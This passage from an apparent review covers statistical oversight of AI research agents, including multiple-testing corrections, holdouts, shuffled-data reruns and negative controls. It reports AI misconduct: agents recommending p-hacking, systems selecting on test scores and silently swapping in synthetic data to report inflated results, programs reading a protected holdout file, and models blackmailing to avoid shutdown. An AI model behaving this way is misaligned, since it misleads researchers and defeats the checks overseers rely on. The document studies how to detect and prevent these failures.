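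In "a number of sessions" the agent recommended p-hacking, for instance by removing the readings from unfavourable days. Employees also sometimes got it to look for any week with a significant result. Daley and colleagues do not report how many sessions were affected. Random assignment rules out most confounding and the software does the arithmetic correctly, so the false positives come from the search alone. A four-week test contains 22 different periods of seven consecutive days. If the new version has no effect, testing just the four non-overlapping weeks gives a 19% chance of at least one significant result, and testing all 22 periods raises it further.

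The team now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or dates, data excluded after someone saw the results, and tests extended beyond their planned end. Employees may look anywhere when tracing a fault, but they should base launch decisions on the metrics, criteria and duration fixed beforehand. The 2007 working group on genetic replication asked for a similar commitment in advance. Daley and colleagues do not report whether their audits have reduced p-hacking.

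### Systems that select their own best results

A system can favour good-looking results even when its user has no preference. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. In such research, researchers normally train a program on one part of their data, use a second part to choose between versions, and keep a third, the test set, for a single final measurement. If they choose the version with the best test score, that score will be too high on average, which is another case of the winner's curse.

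Both systems use a language model to score or compare their attempts, and this scoring step has access to the test results. To check whether it uses them, Luo and colleagues took sets of five attempts in which the same attempt was best on all three parts of the data. They then reversed only the order of the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training results had the worst test score. If the scoring step ignored the test set, the systems would choose the same attempts after the reversal. The table shows what each system chose in 200 trials with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

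| System | Chose the best in training: original scores | Chose the best in training: reversed scores | Chose the worst in training: original scores | Chose the worst in training: reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

Both systems selected on test results, and The AI Scientist v2 did so more strongly. This inflates a published score more when the test set is smaller or the system makes more attempts. With five equally good methods that are right 70% of the time, picking the best test score adds at most about 1.7 percentage points with 1,000 test examples and 0.5 points with 10,000. Picking from hundreds of attempts would add more.

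This bias, like publication bias in genetics, does not depend on what any individual hopes to find. A more capable language model would not necessarily remove it, but developers could by hiding the test results until the system has made its choice.

In another experiment, the team secretly reversed a random 20% or 30% of the correct answers in the test set, so even a perfect method should have scored only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. It had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, and its papers did not always mention this. It had not looked at the test answers during training. Agent Laboratory made undisclosed substitutions in two of 20 runs. The logs for one of these runs included the explanation that synthetic data would speed up the work. Luo and colleagues suspect that The AI Scientist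 v2's internal feedback favours quick solutions with high scores.

Some of the systems' other choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on a list about 80% of the time, and its choice of accuracy measure depended mainly on which one came first in the instructions. The AI Scientist v2, however, chose easy datasets more often when the instructions listed the best previous score on each dataset. The share of its choices that came from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%.

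### Detecting selection from logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model acting as a reviewer could detect these problems. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 examples, half of which had the flaw. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. The table shows the percentage of examples it classified correctly.

| Flaw | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
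|---|---|---|
| Choosing convenient datasets | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Training on test data | 45.5 | 80.0 |
| Misusing accuracy measures | 49.0 | 73.5 |
| Selecting on test results | 53.5 | 70.0 |
| All four | 51.4 | 74.0 |

The reviewer did no better than chance when it saw only the paper. This supports the demand by Nihar Shah, one of the study's three authors, that journals audit logs and code. But the reviewer was a language model, so human experts might do better or worse, and the team had inserted some of the flaws by hand.

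An accuracy of 74% is also too low to justify rejecting papers automatically. With logs and code, the reviewer caught 78% of the flawed examples but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 10 of every 100 papers were flawed, it would flag about 8 of those and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would be flawed, so a flag is only a reason to check a paper more closely.

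### Aims of the model itself

A model might also mislead its user for reasons of its own. In experimental scenarios in 2025, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds case studies in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material or coached whistleblowers. A model that sabotages code could presumably also sabotage a data analysis, but that is an extrapolation. Case studies also cannot show how often such behaviour would affect research.

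A false finding looks the same whether it comes from a hidden aim, a tendency to please the user or a mistake. The results of the data-analysis experiments above can all be explained without a hidden aim. GPT-6-Luna's failed restraint, for example, could mean only that the model lacked an accurate representation of how its choices depended on the results. There is therefore little evidence that models corrupt research to serve aims of their own, although few experiments were designed to detect this.

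### Where the genetic rules stop working

The rules of genome-wide studies applied equally to teams with and without a favourite gene. This suggests that similar rules should limit bias from a user's preferences or a scoring rule, provided that someone other than the agent fixes the list of tests and controls the new data.

These rules were designed to catch errors that stay the same when researchers check for them. Ancestry patterns, for example, do not change when researchers adjust for principal components. Isolated associations exposed the faulty chip in the longevity study, but a person who knew about that check and was inventing data could have added matching associations at neighbouring variants. The failures in genetics came mostly from error and ordinary bias, so they are a poor guide to how well the rules would work against an author who adapts to them.

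Reports can be shaped to pass an audit without malicious intent. A system that is rewarded when its reports pass will tend to produce reports that pass, whether or not they are sound. A user who reruns an agent until the auditor approves has the same effect.

With a public dataset and an agent, a user can easily evade preregistration by trying many analyses in an afternoon and then registering the one that worked. When Border's team registered its analysis of depression genes in advance, readers could reasonably trust the plan because a study of that size took great effort. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) observes that a released model can always be run again, so ordinary preregistration cannot restrain research that relies on it. The paper proposes registering an analysis for a model that does not exist yet. This prevents the user from trying the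 analysis on that model first, but an older model might give a good idea of the result.

Logs are harder to evade if the agent does not write them. Bertran's most strongly biased agents were told to hide their goal from readers of the report, but the auditor could still see their searches because software had recorded every step. Luo and colleagues caution that their method may miss deliberate evasion and flaws that leave no trace in the logs. They add that people have hidden messages in papers to win over AI reviewers, and that an AI scientist could do the same. A complete log of one run also does not reveal nine earlier runs that the user discarded. A biobank that allowed analysis only on its own servers could record every run that used its data.

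Data collected after a claim is made are the hardest check to game, because nobody can fit an analysis to measurements that do not exist yet. They offer much less protection if whoever made the claim also chooses the participants, analyses the results and decides whether to publish them.

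## Correcting for the number of analyses an agent tried

New data are expensive, so an overseer will usually want to check first whether a claim is just the luckiest of many attempts. Running 20 independent analyses at a threshold of 0.05 gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive, as calculated earlier. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0025 and the chance to about 5%. The genome-wide threshold does the same for roughly a million tests. Agents have no comparable fixed number of tests because they can always invent another, so the overseer has to limit the number of analyses or find out how many the agent ran.

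### Counting the analyses

Analyses of the same data overlap. An agent that adjusts for age, and then for age and sex, will usually get nearly the same answer twice. If the test statistics of 20 analyses all have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the chance of at least one false positive is about 22%, the same as for five independent tests. Dividing the threshold by 20 is still safe but stricter than necessary.

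Undercounting analyses is worse than overcounting them. If an agent ran 200 independent analyses but reports only 20, the corrected threshold of 0.0025 (0.05/20) leaves a 39% chance of at least one false positive. The AI reviewer that Luo and colleagues tested could not reliably detect selective reporting from papers alone, so the count should come from logs that software writes automatically.

Even a complete log can undercount the analyses that need correcting for. Suppose an agent plots the data, notices that the suspect allele looks more common among depressed women, and runs a single test, on women. If the gap had appeared among men or among people under 40, the agent would have tested them instead. The p-value needs correcting for all the groups the agent might have picked, but the log shows only the one it tested.

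### A threshold for a declared search space

Genotyping chips avoided this problem by fixing the list of tests before anyone saw a result. An overseer could do the same for an agent:

1. List the outcomes, variants, subgroups and adjustments that the agent may use.
2. Multiply them to get the number of possible analyses.
3. Divide 0.05 by that number.
4. Have software run every analysis on the list, and treat anything the agent finds outside it as a lead for a later study.

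The earlier depression example allowed 54 analyses of one gene, which gives a threshold of about 0.0009. The agent's p-value of 0.04 is far above that. With 1,000 variants there are 54,000 analyses, and the threshold is about 9×10⁻⁷. Compared with a single test at 0.05, a study with 80% power needs about 2.2 times as many people for 54 analyses and 4.2 times as many for 54,000. A list of analyses a thousand times longer therefore requires less than twice as many people, which is a smaller increase than one might expect.

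This procedure is inferred from experience in statistical genetics. Its main drawback is that much of an agent's value may lie in thinking of analyses that nobody listed.

### False discovery rates for a stream of claims

An overseer who receives hundreds of claims may tolerate a few false ones if most are true. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, used earlier on the NHANES findings about depression, limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. It requires all the p-values at once, but agents produce claims one after another, and someone may have to act on a claim before the next one is produced.

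Online methods test claims as they arrive. Foster and Stine introduced the idea in 2008, according to *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020), and *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) gave the first guarantee for the false discovery rate itself. The 2015 paper's LORD procedure maintains an allowance for error. As *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains, each test uses some of this allowance and each discovery restores some, so testing can continue indefinitely as long as discoveries keep coming.

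Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built LORD into software for AI research agents. For a target rate of 5% and a starting budget of 0.005, the threshold for test number t is

0.005 × γ(t) + 0.045 × (sum of γ(t − d) over all earlier discoveries)

where d is the number of the test that made each discovery. The γ values are a fixed series that adds up to 1 and starts 0.0535, 0.0116, 0.0099. The threshold for test 1 is 0.005 × 0.0535, or 0.00027. If that test makes a discovery, the threshold for test 2 rises to 0.005 × 0.0116 + 0.045 × 0.0535, or 0.00247. Sargsyan illustrates the procedure with five invented p-values:

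| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.138 | 0.00093 | No |

Test 2 would have been significant at 0.05. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 200 of them true, a fixed threshold of 0.05 found 64% of the real effects, but 41% of its discoveries were false. LORD found 29% of the real effects, and only 1.1% of its discoveries were false. The permitted rate was 5%, so LORD was stricter than necessary here and missed real effects as a result.

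The guarantee has conditions that agents easily break. It assumes that the p-value of a false hypothesis is independent of the others, though *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends it to some cases where neighbouring tests are positively correlated. It also requires the number of tests to be fixed in advance, but an agent may stop just after a lucky run. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* offers a variant that allows for such stopping.

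These corrections also require valid p-values. To compare machine-learning programs, Sargsyan's software originally used a test that treated 30 overlapping portions of the same data as independent. In a check with no real difference to find, this kind of test reported one 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. In a case study of five proposed improvements, the test gave three p-values below 0.0001, all of which passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test of the same five improvements gave p-values between 0.125 and 1.

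### Keeping some data out of the agent's reach

Sargsyan meets the independence condition by testing each hypothesis on its own portion of the data, set aside in advance. This separates the tests cleanly but uses the data inefficiently, because a study of 40,000 people with 20 hypotheses has only 2,000 people for each.

The alternative is to check every hypothesis on the same reserved data, called a holdout, but the holdout becomes less reliable when its results guide later choices. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases with 10,000 measurements each. They assigned every case to one of two classes at random, so no program could predict the classes better than 50% of the time. Among the measurements that passed a check on the holdout, the simulated analyst kept the 500 most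 strongly associated with the classes in the training data. The resulting program appeared more than 63% accurate on the holdout because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the measurements.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout:

1. The analyst works freely on the training data and submits a question, such as how accurate a program is.
2. The algorithm calculates the answer on both sets of data.
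3. If the two answers roughly agree, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the holdout agrees.
4. If they differ by more than a set amount, it returns the holdout answer with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst can ask many questions as long as few of them expose a disagreement, and in the simulation Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than the simulation used. By the paper's formula, answering 1,000 questions to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and at most ten disagreements, takes a holdout of about 17 million people. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in the simulation and did not intend the theoretical ones for direct use. But even the simulation allowed the two answers to differ by 0.04, or four percentage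 points, which is more than the three-point gap in the depression example. Thresholdout therefore seems better suited to checking predictions than to finding the small effects typical of genetics. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a version that can confirm a wider range of hypotheses before publication.

A holdout is useless if the agent can read it. Sargsyan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write analysis programs, told it where the reserved data were, and in half the cases also told it to maximise its score using any data it could find. All 99 working programs written under that instruction tried to open the reserved file, and none of the programs written under ordinary instructions did. Every attempt succeeded when the file was protected only by a request not to look, and every attempt failed when the operating system hid it. But hiding a file cannot protect a public dataset, because the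 agent may be able to get another copy.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Reserving data does not help when a language model creates the data, for instance by labelling thousands of texts, because a researcher can reword the prompt until the labels support the desired claim. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes that researchers choose the prompt and analysis using current models and register them with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the registered analysis on the first eligible model released after registration.

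The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks where no effect existed. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were written by AI. In the other, they read food diaries from two consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. A combination counted as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs. In the review task, 17 of the 23 hacks that worked on one model failed on the next, as did 32 of 44 in the diary task. The team also registered its own experiment in March 2026, and six of seven hacks failed on the first eligible model released afterwards. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

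Chance could explain most of the diary result. Each model judged 100 pairs, and a model guessing at random would have a 31% chance of picking the later day in at least 53 of them. If the hacks were pure luck, about 69% of them would fail on the next model, close to the 73% observed. The protocol is meant to stop lucky results, so this is some evidence that it works, but we learn little from it about prompts that push every model in the same direction.

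The protocol also doesn't help in the depression example, because the DNA and health records already exist and the same code gives the same p-value whichever model runs it.

### POPPER and e-values

Agents often test one hypothesis in several ways and decide as they go whether to continue. Ordinary p-values do not account for this. Someone who tests the data after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false positive.

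An e-value is a measure of evidence that remains valid when an analyst stops early or adds tests. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) defines it as a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) compares it to a gambler's wealth. Someone who starts with 1 and bets against a true null hypothesis at fair odds gains nothing on average, however they choose their bets and when to stop. Their chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Multiplying e-values is like staking all the winnings on the next bet, so a product of 20 is significant at the 5% level.

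Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used e-values in POPPER, a system of agents named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists can refute hypotheses but never prove them. Given a claim such as "gene A regulates the immune signal interleukin-2", POPPER works in rounds:

1. One agent proposes a consequence of the claim that the data could contradict. It sees the names and descriptions of the data columns but not the data.
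2. A language model scores how closely the proposed test bears on the claim and rejects weak ones.
3. Another agent writes and runs the code and reports a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by those from earlier rounds.
5. It accepts the claim if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate. Otherwise it tries another test, up to a set limit.

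The conversion formula is e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1. With κ at 0.5 this becomes e = 0.5/√p. Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.03:

| p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.10 | 1.58 | 3.95 |
| 0.03 | 2.89 | 11.4 |

The product is below the 20 needed at the 5% level but above the 10 needed at the 10% level. A fourth test with a p-value of 0.08 would raise it to just above 20, while one with a p-value of 0.60 would lower it to about 7. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, gives the same three tests a combined p-value of 0.006. But it assumes that the tests are independent and that their number is fixed in advance, and an agent that decides as it goes satisfies neither assumption. The product method allows this flexibility but requires stronger evidence from a single test, which needs a p-value of about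 0.0006 to reach 20 on its own.

The error guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, if the main claim is false, the effect each test is meant to detect must also be absent. Second, the agents must choose each test without having seen its data, including during training. Third, the decision to stop may depend only on the results so far. Language models do not meet these conditions automatically, so POPPER hides the data from the agent that designs the tests and checks each test's relevance.

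The experiments in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* set α at 10%. They used 86 published hypotheses from six fields, along with two sets of claims about genes that regulate immune signals. They created false claims by scrambling the data. The table shows the percentage of false claims accepted, followed by the percentage of true claims accepted.

| Method | Six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
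|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 / 63.8 | 8.2 / 58.0 | 8.5 / 59.1 |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4 / 61.0 | 34.0 / 89.7 | 30.0 / 71.7 |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 31.1 / 74.1 | 26.4 / 80.0 | 17.3 / 65.0 |
| A general-purpose agent (ReAct) | 7.8 / 38.3 | 0 / 1.0 | 0 / 2.0 |

POPPER kept its error rate close to the target and found far more true claims than the general-purpose agent. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians had error rates and power similar to POPPER's on a sample of the interleukin-2 claims but took almost ten times as long. With so few participants, the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference in error rates or power.

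These results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and depended heavily on the model. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 claims. The arithmetic was the same, but the p-values going into it were wrong or irrelevant. Even with Sonnet, 36% of 128 failures involved misinterpreting a p-value, and 17% involved a test that did not follow from the claim. The researchers saw no p-hacking among the failures.

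One false positive concerned the gene RAB39A. The first agent sensibly proposed testing whether variants near the gene affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The second agent instead looked up whether variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and converted the answer into a highly significant p-value. The association may well be real, but it does not show that RAB39A regulates interleukin-2. Because e-values are multiplied across rounds, one such mistake can decide the result. A p-value of one in a million becomes an e-value of 500, which exceeds the threshold at once and ends the testing before another round can produce contrary evidence.

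POPPER also controls the error rate for one claim at a time. If one in ten of the claims it receives is true, then based on the interleukin-2 figures, only about 44% of the claims it accepts would be true. Huang and colleagues suggest dividing α by the number of claims or using eBH, a false discovery rate method for e-values. eBH ranks m claims from strongest to weakest and accepts the top k if the weakest of them has an e-value of at least m/(αk). With 100 claims and α at 5%, it can accept ten only if each has an e-value of at least 200. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies this approach to findings about how AI models behave, and notes that work on AI scientists has not systematically assessed how reliable their findings are.

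### The dispute over stricter thresholds

A simpler proposal is to lower the significance threshold for everyone. In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) recommended 0.005 instead of 0.05 for claims of new discoveries, and cited genetics as a field that had already adopted a stricter threshold. They argued that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence because it multiplies the odds that an effect exists by at most about 3.4. For a p-value of 0.005, the figure is between 14 and 26. If one hypothesis is true for every ten that are false, at least 33% of significant findings are false at a threshold of 0.05, even with perfect power, compared with about 5% at 0.005. Studies would need about 70% more participants to keep the same power.

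Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, objected that genetics was a poor precedent. Geneticists still accept a 5% chance of a false positive in each study, and use a lower threshold for each test only because they run so many. Lakens and colleagues also feared that larger original studies would leave less money for replications, and wanted researchers to choose and justify a threshold for each study before collecting data. Benjamin's team had pointed out that 50% of psychology findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of weaker ones. Lakens and colleagues replied that p-hacking could explain part of the difference, because it tends to produce p-values just under 0.05.

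Some geneticists derived their significance threshold from the number of tests and others from the low prior probability of any one association, so there is precedent for both approaches. For AI agents, the number of tests matters more. In an afternoon, an agent can run 138 independent analyses, which gives it an even chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.005 when no effect exists. A uniform threshold of 0.005 would therefore hardly restrain an agent, though it would slow down a person who analyses data by hand.

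### What no threshold corrects

Benjamin and colleagues acknowledged that a lower threshold does not address confounding, and neither do the more elaborate methods. In the earlier example of two ancestry groups, an allele with no effect had a p-value of about one in a billion. POPPER would convert that p-value into an e-value of nearly 16,000. LORD would count the confounded association as a discovery and add to the budget, which would make the next false claim easier to accept.

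A correction also cannot account for runs that the user discarded. If a user does ten runs on separate datasets, each perfectly corrected at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. Preregistration has the same weakness, because a researcher can privately register many plans and reveal only the one that worked. According to *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, one registry blocks near-duplicate plans and another makes every plan public after a delay.

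Even an honestly kept log can leave out tests. For example, a log for any one of the NHANES papers on depression would not have included the tests behind the other 27.

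## Shuffled data and negative controls as tests of an agent's claims

A correction for multiple testing fails if the count of tests is wrong or the agent miscalculated its p-values, and an overseer can rarely rule out either. Genomic control instead estimates a study's bias from the many variants that should show little or no effect. An overseer can similarly run the whole agent on data where no true effect exists and see what it reports.

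### Running the agent on shuffled data

In the depression example, the overseer would take these steps:

1. Decide how to measure the strength of a claim, for instance by the smallest p-value in the agent's report.
2. Run the agent on the real data.
3. Copy the data and shuffle the diagnoses among the participants, so that only chance can link them to a gene.
4. Run the agent on the copy with the same prompt, model and time limit, without mentioning the shuffle.
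5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and count the claims in each run.
6. Rank the real result among the shuffled runs.

If b of B shuffled runs give evidence at least as strong as the real run, then

empirical p-value = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

Suppose the agent's best p-value on the real data is 0.001, and it finds one at least as small in 9 of 199 shuffled runs. The empirical p-value is (9 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 0.05. Accounting for the agent's wide search raises the p-value from 0.001 to 0.05, about the same as correcting for 50 independent tests. The formula adds one to both counts because the real run is itself one of the 200. If the gene has no link with depression, the real run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of p-values, so it has a 10 in 200 chance of being among the ten smallest.

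The number of claims is informative too. If the agent makes 12 claims from the real data and an average of nine from the shuffled copies, luck could account for about three quarters of the 12.

This method doesn't require counting the tests or having valid p-values, because an agent that uses a faulty test on the real data will also use it on the shuffled data. It also accounts for the analyses the agent would have run if the data had looked different, which logs don't contain. But the shuffled runs must repeat everything the user did. If the user ran the agent ten times and kept the best report, each shuffled result must also be the best of ten runs.

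The main drawback of shuffling is the computing it requires. With B shuffles, an empirical p-value cannot fall below 1/(B + 1). *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) used 400 shuffles, so it could not report a p-value below about 0.0025. Reaching the genome-wide threshold would take about 20 million runs. Testing a single claim is more affordable. A run of OpenScientist, the open-source biomedical agent, costs less than $10 according to Roberts and colleagues, so 199 shuffled runs would cost under $2,000. Kosmos takes up to 12 hours per run, so 199 runs could take about 100 days in sequence, though an overseer could run many at once.

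*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) proposes a very similar procedure. It shuffles each column of the data or replaces the outcomes with random draws, reruns the agent, and uses the answers as the null distribution. The agent answers on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), which gives the ranking more detail than a yes or no would. The paper also tests whether the agent's conclusion stays the same after changes that should not matter, such as adding a leading statement to the prompt. Shuffled data would expose an agent that answers from memory, as some did in OmicsBench, because the agent would still report the textbook result.

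### What runs without a true effect have found

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measured how much an agent's search inflates its error rate. The team removed the treatment effect from 240 experiments and had eleven language models analyse each one. The models spent ten rounds looking for a better way to adjust the analysis, and saw the estimate and p-value after every attempt. They reported a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of the experiments, when 5% would be expected. The rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9% in a second version, where the data arrived in batches and the models had to fix each round's method before seeing that round's data. When the team applied all the methods from this version to the complete data and reported the most significant result, the rate rose to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The methods were therefore sound, and the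 excess came from choosing among them after seeing the results.

These rates are far below the rates of up to 98% that Gunsilius and colleagues found when they asked agents for a compelling finding. An agent's error rate can change with the prompt, so the shuffled runs need to use the same prompt that produced the claim.

Shuffling can also test whether a safeguard works. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes an automated audit that looks for features of test questions that are associated with a language model's errors. The team shuffled the errors 50,000 times. In one setting, the audit found at least one false association in 22.6% of the shuffled datasets, and in 8.4%, at least one also survived a check on held-out data. A stricter setting lowered these figures to 9.8% and 3.7%.

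### Choosing what to shuffle

If a study has many readings from each participant, shuffling the readings one by one treats them as independent, which makes chance results look rarer than they are. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which tests models that classify brain recordings, avoids this in one dataset by shuffling diagnoses between participants and giving every segment of a participant's recording the same diagnosis.

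A shuffle can also change too little. In one check, *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* shifts quarterly records of companies' actions in time. The real data scored 0.658, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A shift of one quarter still gave scores of 0.627 to 0.675, because it left most of the real pattern in place. Shifts of five to eight quarters lowered the score to about 0.5. An overseer who used only short shifts would wrongly dismiss the real result.

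### Why a shuffle cannot reveal confounding

Shuffling the outcome among all the participants breaks its link with the gene, but also its links with ancestry, income and everything else. The shuffled runs therefore show what chance and searching can produce without confounding. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* reports a model that scored 0.793 on real labels and averaged 0.502 over 100 shuffles, but states that such a test does not rule out confounding.

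Shuffling can give a misleading result, as it would in the earlier example, where pooling two ancestry groups gave a false odds ratio of 2.36. If an overseer shuffled illness status among all 2,000 people, the odds ratio would rarely exceed 1.3. The false odds ratio would be higher than those from all 199 shuffled runs, giving the lowest possible p-value, 0.005.

If the overseer knows who belongs to which group, they can shuffle only within each group. Group A keeps its higher rates of both illness and the allele, so the shuffled datasets also have odds ratios of around 2.36. The real result then falls near the middle of the ranking, with a p-value of about 0.5. The overseer needs other checks for confounders that nobody has recorded.

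### Negative controls for confounding

A negative-control outcome is one that the supposed cause cannot affect but that shares its confounders. *Comparative effectiveness of two first-line, ICI-based regimens for advanced HCC* compares two immunotherapies for liver cancer and uses knee osteoarthritis as the control, because neither treatment should influence it. If one group had more knee osteoarthritis, the groups would probably differ in something else, such as age or weight. *How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses using negative controls* points out that an outcome recorded before treatment began can serve the same purpose. A negative-control outcome must also be common enough to give the test adequate power.

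An overseer could give the agent the same dataset but replace the real outcome with a control outcome. In the depression example, the control could be where each person's grandparents were born, which a person's own alleles cannot change. If the agent finds that the suspect allele "predicts" the birthplace, ancestry could also explain the allele's link with depression. Using many control outcomes would come closest to genomic control. With 50 of them and no bias, two or three should be significant at 0.05, and a count of 15 would be a clear warning. Testing a whole agent this way extends the use of negative controls in epidemiology.

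A negative-control exposure replaces the supposed cause. Suppose an agent reports that children are shorter if their mothers drank alcohol during pregnancy. The father's drinking in the same months reflects much of the same family background but does not reach the fetus. If it is just as strongly associated with the child's height, the family's circumstances are the more likely explanation. *Are there non-linear relationships between alcohol consumption and long-term health?* states that a causal effect is likely only if the association of interest is stronger than the control's.

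Neither kind of control is conclusive. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper, advises researchers to write down the suspected confounders and the expected direction of the bias before choosing a control, since a control that does not share a confounder cannot detect it. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's pitfalls, adds that measurement error or missing data can produce a false association with the control even if the main result is sound. Two opposing biases can also cancel and make a confounded study look unconfounded.

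Geneticists used comparisons within families to test alleles, and such comparisons can also test other supposed causes. If an agent claims that drinking raises blood pressure, it could compare brothers who drink different amounts, which removes the influence of their childhood home and part of their genetic differences. According to the review of alcohol studies, such pairs may be hard to find, and researchers still have to measure whatever else differs between the brothers. Comparisons within sites remove differences in how laboratories or hospitals work. In the 2010 longevity study, comparing centenarians only with controls tested on the same type of chip would have exposed the misread variants.

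Adjusting for hidden structure is useful when an analysis ignores groups in the data. Principal components and mixed models can often detect or represent these groups. In one test by Roberts and colleagues, OpenScientist compared brain cells with and without the protein tangles typical of Alzheimer's disease. The cells came from only eight donors, and cells from the same donor resemble each other. The agent noted this and checked whether the results agreed across donors, but it did not propose a mixed model. It also based its explanation partly on the gene TMEM175 because the difference in the gene's activity was statistically significant, though only about 1%. Treating thousands of cells as independent makes it easy for differences this small to reach significance.

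### An outside audit of Kosmos

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three claims that Kosmos had made about radiation and cancer. They reconstructed each analysis and repeated it with thousands of randomly chosen genes or gene sets to see how often these did as well as the ones Kosmos had named. They did not rerun the agent on shuffled data.

Kosmos claimed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that switches on other genes when DNA is damaged. It also claimed that in breast cancer cells, the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicts how strongly radiation turns certain groups of genes down or up. Finally, it proposed a 12-gene score to predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment.

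| Claim | Sample | Result | Random genes or sets that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five repair genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| OGT predicts which cells turn genes down | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| CDO1 predicts which cells turn genes up | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
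| 12 genes predict relapse: ranking of patients | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.66% | Ambiguous |
| 12 genes predict relapse: size of effect | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% | Ambiguous |

Nusrat and Nusrat count one claim as supported, one as ambiguous and one as false, although the one they count as supported is only half of the claim about breast cancer cells.

The p53 claim is better described as unsupported than refuted. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 ways, and two of those rankings would give a perfect correlation in either direction, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.083, which is above the 0.05 threshold. The data therefore neither supported the claim nor could have disproved it, and Kosmos should not have presented it as a finding.

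The comparison with random genes may have been too easy a test for CDO1. Only 0.39% of random genes did as well, but in a dataset of 20,000 genes that is about 80 genes. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching the dataset for strong correlations, it was bound to find a gene that did as well. The comparison shows that CDO1 is unusual, but it does not correct for choosing CDO1 because it was unusual. Running the whole agent on shuffled data would have corrected for that. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos and that CDO1 needs testing on independent data.

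The prostate result shows why random gene sets can be a better comparison than no association at all. The usual test gave the 12-gene score a p-value of 0.007, but many genes are more active in fast-growing tumours, so a random set often predicts relapse too. The score ranked patients better than most random sets did. Given two patients, it identified the one who would relapse sooner about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its hazard ratio was unremarkable, but that deserves less weight because the ratio measures the change in risk per unit of the score. A score that barely varies between patients can have a large hazard ratio and still separate them poorly.

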